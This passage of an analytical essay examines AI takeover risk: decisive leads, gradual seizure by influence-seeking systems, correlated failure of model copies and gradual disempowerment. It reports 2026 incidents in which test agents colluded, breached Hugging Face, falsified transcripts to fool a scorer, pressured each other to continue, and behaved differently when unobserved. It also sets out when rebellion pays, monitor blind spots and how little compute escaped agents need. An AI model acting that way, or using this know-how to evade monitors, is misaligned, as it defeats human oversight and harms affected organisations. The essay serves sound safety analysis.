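| 10% | 20 days | 2 months | 3 months |
| 30% | 26 days | 6 months | 11 months |

With a 30% share, the leader needs a year to regain its six-month lead. After two years it is ahead by 6.5 years of old-pace progress. Extending that to thirty years of progress would take almost ten years from the start, or about one year at 100 times the old pace. The example leaves out leaks, which would shorten the lead, and the possibility that the leader's secrets make its own research faster than everyone else's, which would lengthen it.

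Kokotajlo guesses that a single company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff and that leads of this length are reasonably common today. But he has given up the claim that a leader has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead while everything speeds up. He now thinks that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

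The beliefs Kokotajlo kept are not well tested. He says he hasn't investigated them in detail, and in a 2019 post called *How common is it for one entity to have a 3 year lead*, he asked readers for examples of three-year leads. In the discussion below his review, he conceded that power might depend on the lead in ideas. If it does, the mistake matters less, because the lead in ideas grows from the first day in the table's lower two rows.

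Anthropic's acceleration is some evidence that a developer's speed depends more on its own AI than on conditions that help every developer. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic's staff were getting their biggest gains from an internal model that outsiders couldn't use. But a rival with a similar model of its own would accelerate in the same way a little later, so the two would again differ only in timing.

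### Why being ahead may not be enough

Moving the Germany of 1939 back to 1910 would also cut it off from the suppliers its army relied on. Nobody in 1910 could have sold it enough fuel or steel of the right quality, so its tanks might have beaten every army they met and then run out of petrol. Germany might instead have captured western Europe's industry in time to rebuild its supply there. We can't know which would have happened, so the number of years by which one side leads is a poor measure of its strength. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with far better weapons than its opponents, who relied largely on weapons left over from a war that ended in 1989, and it still suffered a political defeat.

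An AI developer similarly depends on others for electricity, replacement chips, and government permission to operate. Thirty years of progress in algorithms would not by itself supply any of these.

Christiano doubts that a small lead would be decisive in a slow takeoff, because if slightly weaker AI provides nearly the same military power, the leader's rivals are almost as strong. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which discusses how China might react to American superintelligence ("ASI"), likewise argues that the gap in capability is what matters. Reaching a milestone a week early wouldn't give the United States supremacy if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good. Issa Rice's wiki questions the assumption that the gap would be small, because the first general AI could still be much better than the narrow systems before it.

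Nuclear weapons further protect a side that is only slightly behind. Two guests Rodriguez interviewed about AI and deterrence point out that no country can rehearse a first strike against the real target, so it can't be confident of success. If an opponent had 1,000 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 50.

Christiano had also objected on grounds of size, in an online reading group on Bostrom's book that KatjaGrace (2014) introduced in *Superintelligence 7*. The group was discussing a team with a budget of a billion dollars, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs. AI companies have grown since then, but OpenAI, which was spending about $13 billion a year on compute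 alone in 2025, would still need about 13 doublings to match the world economy, compared with 17 for the 2014 team, and governments would notice most of that growth.

Christiano allowed one exception, which is that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most. The shift would have to be a surprise, because investors and governments who saw it coming would buy or build their own share first.

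Christiano and Kokotajlo largely agree about countries. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. A government can also pay for a secret project by taxing the whole growing economy, whereas a company that refuses to sell its discoveries loses income to rivals that do sell.

Kokotajlo thinks the comparison with war is misleading for companies. He imagines a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism with much better technology and perhaps some dirty tricks. In the reading group's discussion, he used the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru to make a similar point. Critics had noted that Cortés relied on disease and on large numbers of local allies, and Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. The conquests show that a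 small group can take over a large state by exploiting its divisions. They are weaker evidence about a slow takeoff, in which the larger side has years to learn what it is dealing with.

### Advantage without a hard takeoff

Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, suggests looking for a single ability to attack that beats the corresponding human defence, whereas most of this debate treats power as being ahead in general. In his example, an AI is superb at biological warfare but only moderately good at production and logistics. It releases plagues that devastate society, then uses drone factories it bought legally to take over the facilities people have abandoned. It wouldn't need to be far more intelligent than people, so how far AI can improve itself might not matter here.

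Sotala draws on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers adopt new technology sooner than defenders and need to succeed only once. An AI also can't catch a disease, so it has less reason than a country to fear that a biological weapon will spread back to its own side.

In the same scenario, an AI that runs on electricity from human-operated power plants would destroy itself by destroying the operators, unless it could replace them. This dependence protects people, but less so as companies automate power plants, factories and repairs. It also protects them less if the AI expects people to shut it down anyway and has little to lose. Sotala describes a possible route without estimating how likely it is. Much depends on defences such as vaccines and disease monitoring, which governments would have time to improve during a slow takeoff if they chose to.

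An AI could do terrible damage without any prospect of ruling the world. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) therefore defines a *major strategic advantage* as enough superiority to threaten human society with a catastrophe, whether or not the holder would win or even survive. A catastrophe here means serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths.

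Near-equal rivals are much less reassuring by this standard. They can stop one another from dominating the world, but ten million people could die first. Competition can also make an AI attack sooner. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 20% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that another AI will strike before then. Waiting would lower its chance to 2%, so it does better to attack now, although it will almost certainly fail. Sotala calls this scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs".

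He also describes a gradual route, in which companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) adds that the routes can combine. An AI that had slowly acquired much power might later find a way to become far more powerful suddenly.

### What scarce chips change

If scarce hardware slows everyone's progress, a lead of a given length gives less of an advantage. This is the most reassuring effect of scarce hardware, but it disappears if software progress speeds up anyway.

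When chips are scarce, it also matters more who owns them. A new type of battleship could make older fleets obsolete, but any country with suitable shipyards could soon build its own, so the lasting gap was between countries with shipyards and those without. This counts against Kokotajlo's use of warships as an example of decisive technology. Similarly, a rival that steals a model but has few chips can run only a few copies of it. A stolen discovery helps rivals catch up when chips are plentiful, but when they are scarce it helps mainly those who already have large data centres.

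The size of both effects is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose one developer is six months ahead, and software at the old pace becomes three times as efficient each year. The leader's software is then 3^(0.5*s*) times as efficient as its rivals', where *s* is the speed-up. Multiplying by its chips gives its share of the world's effective compute:

| Pace of software progress | Leader's software advantage | Share if it owns 20% of the chips | Share if it owns 50% |
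|---|---|---|---|
| as before | 1.7 times | 30% | 63% |
| 2 times | 3 times | 43% | 75% |
| 10 times | 243 times | 98% | more than 99% |

If software improves at the old pace, a developer's share of the chips matters more than its software lead. A leading developer with a fifth of the chips has less effective compute than its rivals combined, and a rival with twice as many chips would already be ahead of it. If software improves ten times as fast, the software lead outweighs any likely difference in hardware.

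The bottom row assumes that the leader keeps its full six-month lead, which Kokotajlo no longer believes. If the lead shrinks to 18 days, the figures are the same as in the top row. The example also assumes that software improves equally well on any amount of hardware. If the best algorithms need very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a leader with few chips would gain less from its discoveries.

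A leader with even 98% of effective compute would not necessarily have power over the world. A fixed stock of chips limits how many AI workers the leader can run, and those workers would still need laboratories, factories and time to turn designs into weapons. Data centres are also large, conspicuous and dependent on the power grid, so an alarmed government can find them and switch them off. Scarce compute makes this easier, because there are fewer data centres to find and the leader can't quickly build replacements elsewhere.

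Scarce chips help keep power divided only if several rivals own them and software progress stays fairly slow. A shortage that leaves one company or government with half the chips makes a decisive lead more likely than plentiful hardware would.

### Whether people or an AI hold the lead

A developer can be far ahead of its rivals without controlling the AI it has built. If people do control the leading system, the outcome depends on their intentions and on whether others, such as staff, courts and governments, can restrain them. They might do nothing with their advantage. Kokotajlo imagines a responsible project using it to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. A less responsible project could use a fully obedient AI to seize power.

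If the system pursues its own aims, the company's lead belongs to the AI. In his conversation with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo reasons that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, roughly ten minds decide almost everything, and nobody yet knows how to make sure of what those minds value.

It may be hard to tell from outside which of these situations the world is in. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI's advice on strategy. The advice makes the company steadily more powerful, while code that the AI wrote secretly sabotages other developers' systems. Google's managers remain formally in charge, but nobody wants to risk their job by overruling an adviser that has never been wrong.

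Rivalry between companies does little to reduce the risk of losing control. Two developers could have equal chips and equally good models, so that neither could dominate the other, but both of their AI systems could still be far ahead of the people supposed to supervise them.

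## Judging whether AI systems could seize control during a gradual transition

AI systems could take over without any developer pulling far ahead of the rest. If systems from several companies ran much of the economy, they could turn against people at about the same time, even if none of them was much better than the previous year's models. Christiano describes this scenario in the second half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thinks fast progress makes the danger worse, but he is "scared even if we have several years".

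### Where power-seeking systems might come from

Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, whatever the motive behind it. Suppose one model gives customers good answers because it has learned the aim its developers intended, and another gives equally good answers because it has learned to seek influence and good answers win it more users. Their scores are the same, so training doesn't favour the first over the second.

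Nobody knows how often training would produce the second kind. Christiano worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. Training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn roughly the right aim before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Christiano doubts that this is enough, because if the model's grasp of the aim is still imperfect by then, a slightly stronger drive for influence could raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems will appear by default. He thinks it less likely, but possible, that they will appear almost every time even if developers try hard to prevent it.

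### From useful systems to a takeover

If some systems do seek influence, a takeover could follow in four steps:

1. *Companies and governments deploy the systems widely because they are useful.* Ordinary yearly improvement is enough for this, without a jump. It does take enough chips to run many copies, so a shortage limits how many jobs AI can do. The most valuable jobs would probably get the chips first.
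2. *The systems behave well while that brings them more influence.* They have to understand their situation well enough to recognise when good behaviour pays, and that understanding can grow gradually. They need no hardware beyond what they already run on.
3. *People come to depend on them.* This takes time rather than a jump in capability, so a longer takeoff gives it more room. Scarce chips slow it down, but where the copies work matters more than how many there are. A few thousand copies running power grids and payment systems could be harder to do without than a million writing advertisements.
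4. *A shock or a shared flaw makes many systems fail or defect together.* Christiano expects this during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when people would first be unable to recover. The systems are no more capable the day after than they were the day before, and they already occupy the hardware they need.

An AI system can attempt a takeover suddenly even if the technology has advanced smoothly. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued good behaviour at 0.3. It does better to rebel once the chance of success exceeds 30%. If people's growing dependence raises that chance by one percentage point a month, the system behaves well at 29% and rebels two months later at 31%. Very little else has changed by then, and years of good behaviour would have given no warning. Real systems may not calculate like this, but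 any system that behaves well only while doing so serves its goals has some such threshold.

Christiano expects smaller failures during the transition, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People would understand the general danger but struggle to measure it, and reducing their dependence on AI would be expensive, so they might wait for a clearer warning.

He also describes a version without any visible disaster. Military leaders give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then discover that their emergency response relies on the same systems. A commenter on the essay objected that readers tend to imagine these takeovers without armed force, although any effective army would be robotic by that stage. Until armies are robotic, the systems would still depend on human operators, as in Sotala's plague scenario, which makes this route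 slower than the number of chips would suggest.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, compares a gradual transition with the older scenario of a single AI making breakthroughs nobody else can match. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he names four things that affect whether people keep control: how fast AI develops, how well people understand what the systems are doing, how tightly they restrict deployment, and how well companies and governments coordinate. Scarce hardware mainly affects the speed of development. It doesn't make a model's reasoning easier to understand, and competition for chips could make coordination harder.

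### Why many copies can fail together

Copies of a model start with the same weights, whereas two people trained for the same job still differ in temperament and experience. If one copy defects in an unusual situation, another copy in the same situation will probably defect too, even without the two communicating.

Suppose a country relies on 1,000 AI systems, and a crisis gives each of them a 1% chance of failing. On average 10 will fail, whether or not the failures are correlated. But the chance of many failing at once depends heavily on how many different models the country uses. The table assumes that copies of one model always fail together and that different models fail independently.

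| Systems in use | Chance of losing at least 200 | Chance of losing at least 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different models | practically zero | practically zero |
| 5 models, 200 copies of each | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 model, 1,000 copies | 1% | 1% |

Relying on five models instead of one helps only if the country can survive losing control of one of the five. If losing control of 200 systems is already a disaster, five models are worse than one, because any of them could cause that disaster. Models from different developers also wouldn't fail independently, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes on one another's outputs.

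This risk grows if scarce compute leaves fewer developers at the frontier, because more of the economy will then run on copies of the same few models.

### Running a model takes far less compute than training it

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 2 to run the finished model, and a large training run covers many trillions of tokens.

If the hypothetical model from the earlier count of AI workers, with 100 billion active parameters, took 10^26 FLOP to train, its training would occupy about 39,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% of their top speed. With the same amount of compute, the finished model could process 5 × 10^14 tokens. If a day of skilled work takes 10 million tokens, this is 50 million days of work, so the chips could run 500,000 copies over the next 100 days. If they reach only 5% of their top speed when generating text, they could still run about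 83,000 copies.

Running one copy takes little hardware. A model with 100 billion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, fills 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100 GPUs. Anyone who can train such a model can therefore run a very large number of copies, as Ngo also pointed out.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated, and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined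 the attack.

The agents' coordination went well beyond a shared fault. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective", and together the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. As the attack accelerated, 533 agents were using the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical.

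The agents were also in much the same situation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many copies of a model got stuck and reacted in the same way, as expected from the argument about correlated failure. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board.

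The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek lasting power. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't perform. However, some agents dropped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group's general use, which is closer to what Christiano feared.

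Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Their actions were unsanctioned but not coordinated. Anthropic (2026) found that every copy worked alone, never tried to hide evidence of its actions and never pursued anything beyond its assigned exercise.

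In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed *recklessness* and *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a small sign that its behaviour depends on who is watching, which matters for the second step of Christiano's route.

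The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented people to help persuade a real person to accept malicious code, but the person refused. The agent also left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Agents can coordinate in this way without central direction and without running at the same time.

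AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so these runs don't show how often released products would behave this way. Those test conditions less easily explain the model's persistence. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less prone to this.

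### Whether models could copy themselves

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to switch off. UK AISI tests the separate skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power. Success rates on some of them rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. UK AISI cautions that the improvement has come only in controlled, simplified settings.

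Passing the separate tests doesn't guarantee that a model can do the whole job. Suppose self-replication takes five consecutive steps, and a model gets one attempt at each. With a 60% chance of success per step, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6^5). At 90% per step, that rises to 59%. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore produce a rapid rise in overall success. In newer tests on deliberately vulnerable machines, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that success rose within a year from 6% for Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. These rates may not carry over to real targets, which have defences and owners who can respond.

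### Whether this was a loss of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has called the July events a "significant loss of control". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him saying that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The same article says a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

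OpenAI met that description for part of its own network for some days, since it couldn't stop activity it hadn't noticed. When it noticed, it ended the test runs and quarantined the trained model. The other incidents didn't last either, so the failures of control in 2026 were local and temporary.

### Found, but late

Developers and testers caught and stopped these agents, but the agents in UK AISI's tests had already been misbehaving for three days. UK AISI shut down the test runs within an hour of the first alert, which came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the tests as they ran.

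OpenAI took much longer. Its agents first messaged each other on 12 May. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and the agents had a new message board running the same day. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and 8 days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

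Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. The first search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Detection is improving at least at Anthropic, which has also built monitors that can block actions as they happen. In tests, these monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in Anthropic's incidents.

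But the agents did little to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In every case the stated purpose was to trick the automated scorer, and the agents showed no sign of trying to alter the record of their reasoning. Catching agents like these is weak evidence that people could catch one that was trying to deceive them. In Christiano's route, there may be no bad behaviour to catch until the systems defect.

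Christiano also feared that if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never get a medium-sized warning. The July attack counts against this. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", and pauses in its training followed. But one of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post, that it might be the last such warning. Developers will now train their models not to behave this way. There will be fewer incidents if that works, but also if the models merely learn to avoid getting caught, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

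### Starving stray systems of chips

An escaped AI system should be easier to defeat when chips are scarce. It has to run somewhere, and scarcity gives chip owners more reason to notice that someone else is using their hardware.

A fairly small group of AI agents could still hide among the world's chips. An H100 at 5% of its top speed can run about two copies of the invented model, so 1,200 agents would need about 560 chips. The agents in the July attack used an unusual amount of reasoning. If each agent therefore needs ten times as much compute, the group would need 5,600 chips, or at most about 0.6% of what TSMC produced in 2024 alone. If inference efficiency rises 3.22× a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the same group would need about 540 chips two years later.

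Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes the warning and notes that officials and companies have reported no evidence connecting AI agents to November's outages in America. Most hijacked computers couldn't run a large model, so a shortage of suitable chips would limit how many copies such a swarm could run much more than it would limit the damage those copies could do.

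Cutting off the systems' compute is even harder if they never escaped. The agents in the July attack ran on compute that OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI could stop them with little disruption because they were only doing tests. In Christiano's route, the systems do important work on hardware their owners gave them. People could shut off that hardware, but they would also lose services they had come to depend on. A chip shortage makes this worse because there may be no spare chips to run a replacement.

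### AI systems that check one another

Competing developers might use their AI systems to monitor one another's, and an AI might have good reason to expose a plot by another AI with different aims. The July agents were far from perfectly united. OpenAI found that they got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

The agents still encouraged one another more than they restrained one another. When one agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Agents running on a different model carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so using two models didn't prevent cooperation. However, both models came from OpenAI, and their agents had much the same goal. None of the 2026 incidents tested whether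 systems with opposing aims would expose each other.

AI monitors trained specifically for oversight may be more dependable than rival AI systems. But Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

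Christiano had described this weakness in general terms. He compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. These efforts work only while the people or AI systems doing the checking understand more than those they check. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the checkers have to be AI, and their training could make them seek influence too.

Good monitoring also uses chips. A monitor as large as the model it watches, reading everything the model reads and writes, takes about as much compute as the model itself. Checking every AI worker this way would halve the number of workers a fixed stock of chips can support. A smaller monitor uses less compute but is less likely to understand more than the system it checks. The temptation to settle for a smaller monitor grows as chips become scarcer.

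## Judging whether people could lose control without any seizure of power

In the takeover that Christiano fears, AI systems eventually turn against the people who rely on them. But people could also lose influence to systems that keep doing what their owners ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary yearly improvements in AI could cause this, without a sudden jump in ability or any plot among the systems. Their scenario could happen entirely within a soft takeoff, so expecting smooth progress is no reason to dismiss it.

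### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence that nobody planned, because the institutions can't function without human work and thought. A company pays wages because it needs workers, and the workers spend those wages on things people want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. The importance of this dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

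Culture has also depended on people. A belief needed human believers to spread, so one that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read texts could weaken that limit. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a moody, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. They posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could then fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. Its spread is evidence that a cultural pattern can pass from one company's AI to another's, but it spread largely because people found it interesting, so it doesn't show that this can happen without human help.

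Even dictatorships need people to staff the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were still autocracies, and that this helped turn them into democracies about two generations later.

Competition could end this dependence. If AI makes a decision faster and more cheaply, companies that leave it to people lose business to those that use AI. Companies that employ people also have to follow minimum-wage laws and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Expecting AI to take over a profession can even help bring that about, because students have less reason to train for it and employers then find fewer qualified people. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries.

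People might grow richer while their share of economic and political power shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* form, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic necessities.

### From taxes on wages to taxes on AI

The effect on the state is easiest to see in its tax revenue. Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%, and AI gradually takes over most of the work while total output grows. Wages start at 60% of income, as in the United States, and the other figures are invented.

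| | Before AI | Partway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Profits, increasingly from AI | 40 | 170 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 51 | 85.5 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Wage-tax revenue lost if half the workers strike, as a share of all revenue | 30% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The government ends up with three times the revenue but has much less to lose if its citizens stop working. Before AI, a strike would also cut profits because factories and offices would stand idle, but late in the transition most businesses would keep running. Spending on schools and universities also brings in less revenue than it used to, so a government that cares mainly about its income has less reason to pay for them.

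In this example, people's wages after tax fall from 42 to 10.5. The government could make up the difference with about a third of its late revenue, but whether it does depends on its goodwill or on whatever power voters still have. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such payments reverse the old relationship, because citizens depend on the government for money and it no longer depends on them.

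The evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get their income mainly from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. But its civil servants, soldiers and most of its workers were still people, so we can't infer from its example whether democracy would survive once AI did those jobs too.

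A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes still needs some citizens to enforce its orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated police and armed forces would remove this check, and AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grow.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) includes gradual disempowerment among the dangers that arms control might reduce. It warns that agreements on AI would be hard to verify. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, but nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do.

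The early part of this chain is the easiest to check, because wages should fall as a share of output. Kulveit and colleagues cite a century in which that share was stable, but nearly all of it came before capable AI, so it is weak evidence about the years ahead. Rising wages wouldn't rule out their scenario either. In their simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI can do everything.

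Voters, culture and the market may not correct one another, because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, influence can pass between them for good or ill. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway governments and public attitudes, and AI companies have reasons to do the same. Giving the state more power over AI companies protects people only if the state remains responsive to them. Voters could be given more power over the state, but that helps less if AI systems shape much of what they read.

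### Getting what people can measure

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people can lose influence even if every AI system does its job well. The first half of *What failure looks like* describes how the jobs themselves can be flawed. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, but these are often only a rough guide to what people want.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to reduce reported crime. Preventing a crime costs $1,000, but discouraging a victim from reporting one, perhaps by making the form longer, costs $100. With $50,000, the system can prevent 50 crimes or suppress 500 reports. A weak system may never find the cheaper method, but a strong one probably will. The city can add a survey of victims, but the system could then improve its score by influencing the survey too, and each such correction works only as long as people can recognise what the system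 is doing.

*What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which people really get richer for a while, and informed people disagree about whether things are going well. The forces taking control from them resemble corporate lobbying. Human reasoning then gradually loses out to manipulation that keeps improving through trial and error, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he added that the systems in this half of the essay would probably avoid killing anyone, because developers can train against actions that look terrible on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, and recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow.

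On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. Once they have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could resist being replaced. Only the first obstacle would remain if every AI were obedient, so the possibility of resistance belongs with the takeover scenarios.

### Small harms and a final crisis

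Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system attacking humanity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an *accumulative* route, in which many smaller, familiar harms weaken society until an event it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses.

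Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, while fake recordings make it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that has lost public trust will struggle to respond to an attack on the grid.

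Gradual damage can end abruptly. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 8 a year to AI-related harms and rebuilds 2. A severe shock would remove 50 points. The society would barely survive that shock after eight years, when it has 52 points left, but the shock would destroy it a year later, when it has 46. The ninth year's losses were no larger than any earlier year's, so people looking for a single cause would probably blame the shock.

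The 2010 Flash Crash, when American stock indices fell and recovered in under half an hour, had a similar pattern on a small scale. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that automated trading had spread over years before a large sell order set off a fall that briefly erased almost $1 trillion. The crash is evidence that slow adoption can lead to a sudden failure, but the comparison is limited because the market recovered, while Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires the failure to be permanent.

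These three accounts overlap, but they differ in what causes the harm and what might prevent it.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | *What failure looks like*, first half | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Institutions stop needing people | AI pursues poor measures of what people want | Many AI harms weaken society together |
| Can it happen if AI does what its owners intend? | Yes | No, because the measures miss what they intend | Yes, since some harms come from criminals and governments |
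| How it ends | Lasting loss of influence, with or without a crisis | People gradually lose the ability to steer | An event triggers collapse |
| What would help most | Keeping institutions dependent on people or answerable to them | Training AI on what people really want | Repairing damage and stopping failures from spreading |

Solving misalignment would remove most of the danger in the first half of Christiano's account, but much less in the other two accounts. An obedient AI could still replace a company's staff or help a criminal, if that is what its user wants. So even if a slow takeoff gave researchers time to make AI obedient, that might not be enough to keep people in control.

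### What scarce chips leave for people to do

AI can replace people only where there are enough chips to run it. Suppose the world's chips could do 5% of all human work today, and the stock of chips then stopped growing. If better software made each chip three times as productive every year, the chips could do 15% after one year, 45% after two and 135% after three. With sixfold yearly gains, they could do 30% after one year and 180% after two.

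Five percent is probably too high a starting point. The world has around 3.5 billion workers, and 5% of them is 175 million. Even at the top of the earlier estimate, 13 million workers per million H100s, matching that many workers would require at least 13 million H100s. The next table therefore includes a starting point of 0.1%. It also includes a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 13 months, which is Forethought's estimate for progress at constant compute.

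| Efficiency gain | Time to reach 100%, starting from 5% | Time to reach 100%, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 13 months | 4.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 3 times a year | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times a year | 1.7 years | 3.9 years |

On these assumptions, fixed hardware adds two to eleven years to the time before AI could match the total quantity of human work. That delay is useful, but much shorter than a working life.

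Matching the quantity of work people do is not the same as replacing everyone who does it. The calculation assumes a computer can do all work. If 40% of work is physical or has to happen in person, AI reaches the remaining 60% sooner, after 2.3 years in the threefold case that starts at 5%, but the rest would require robots. Replacement could also be slower because companies take time to reorganise, customers may prefer to deal with people, and developers need some of their chips for training and experiments. But the calculation also leaves out hardware growth, which would bring the dates forward.

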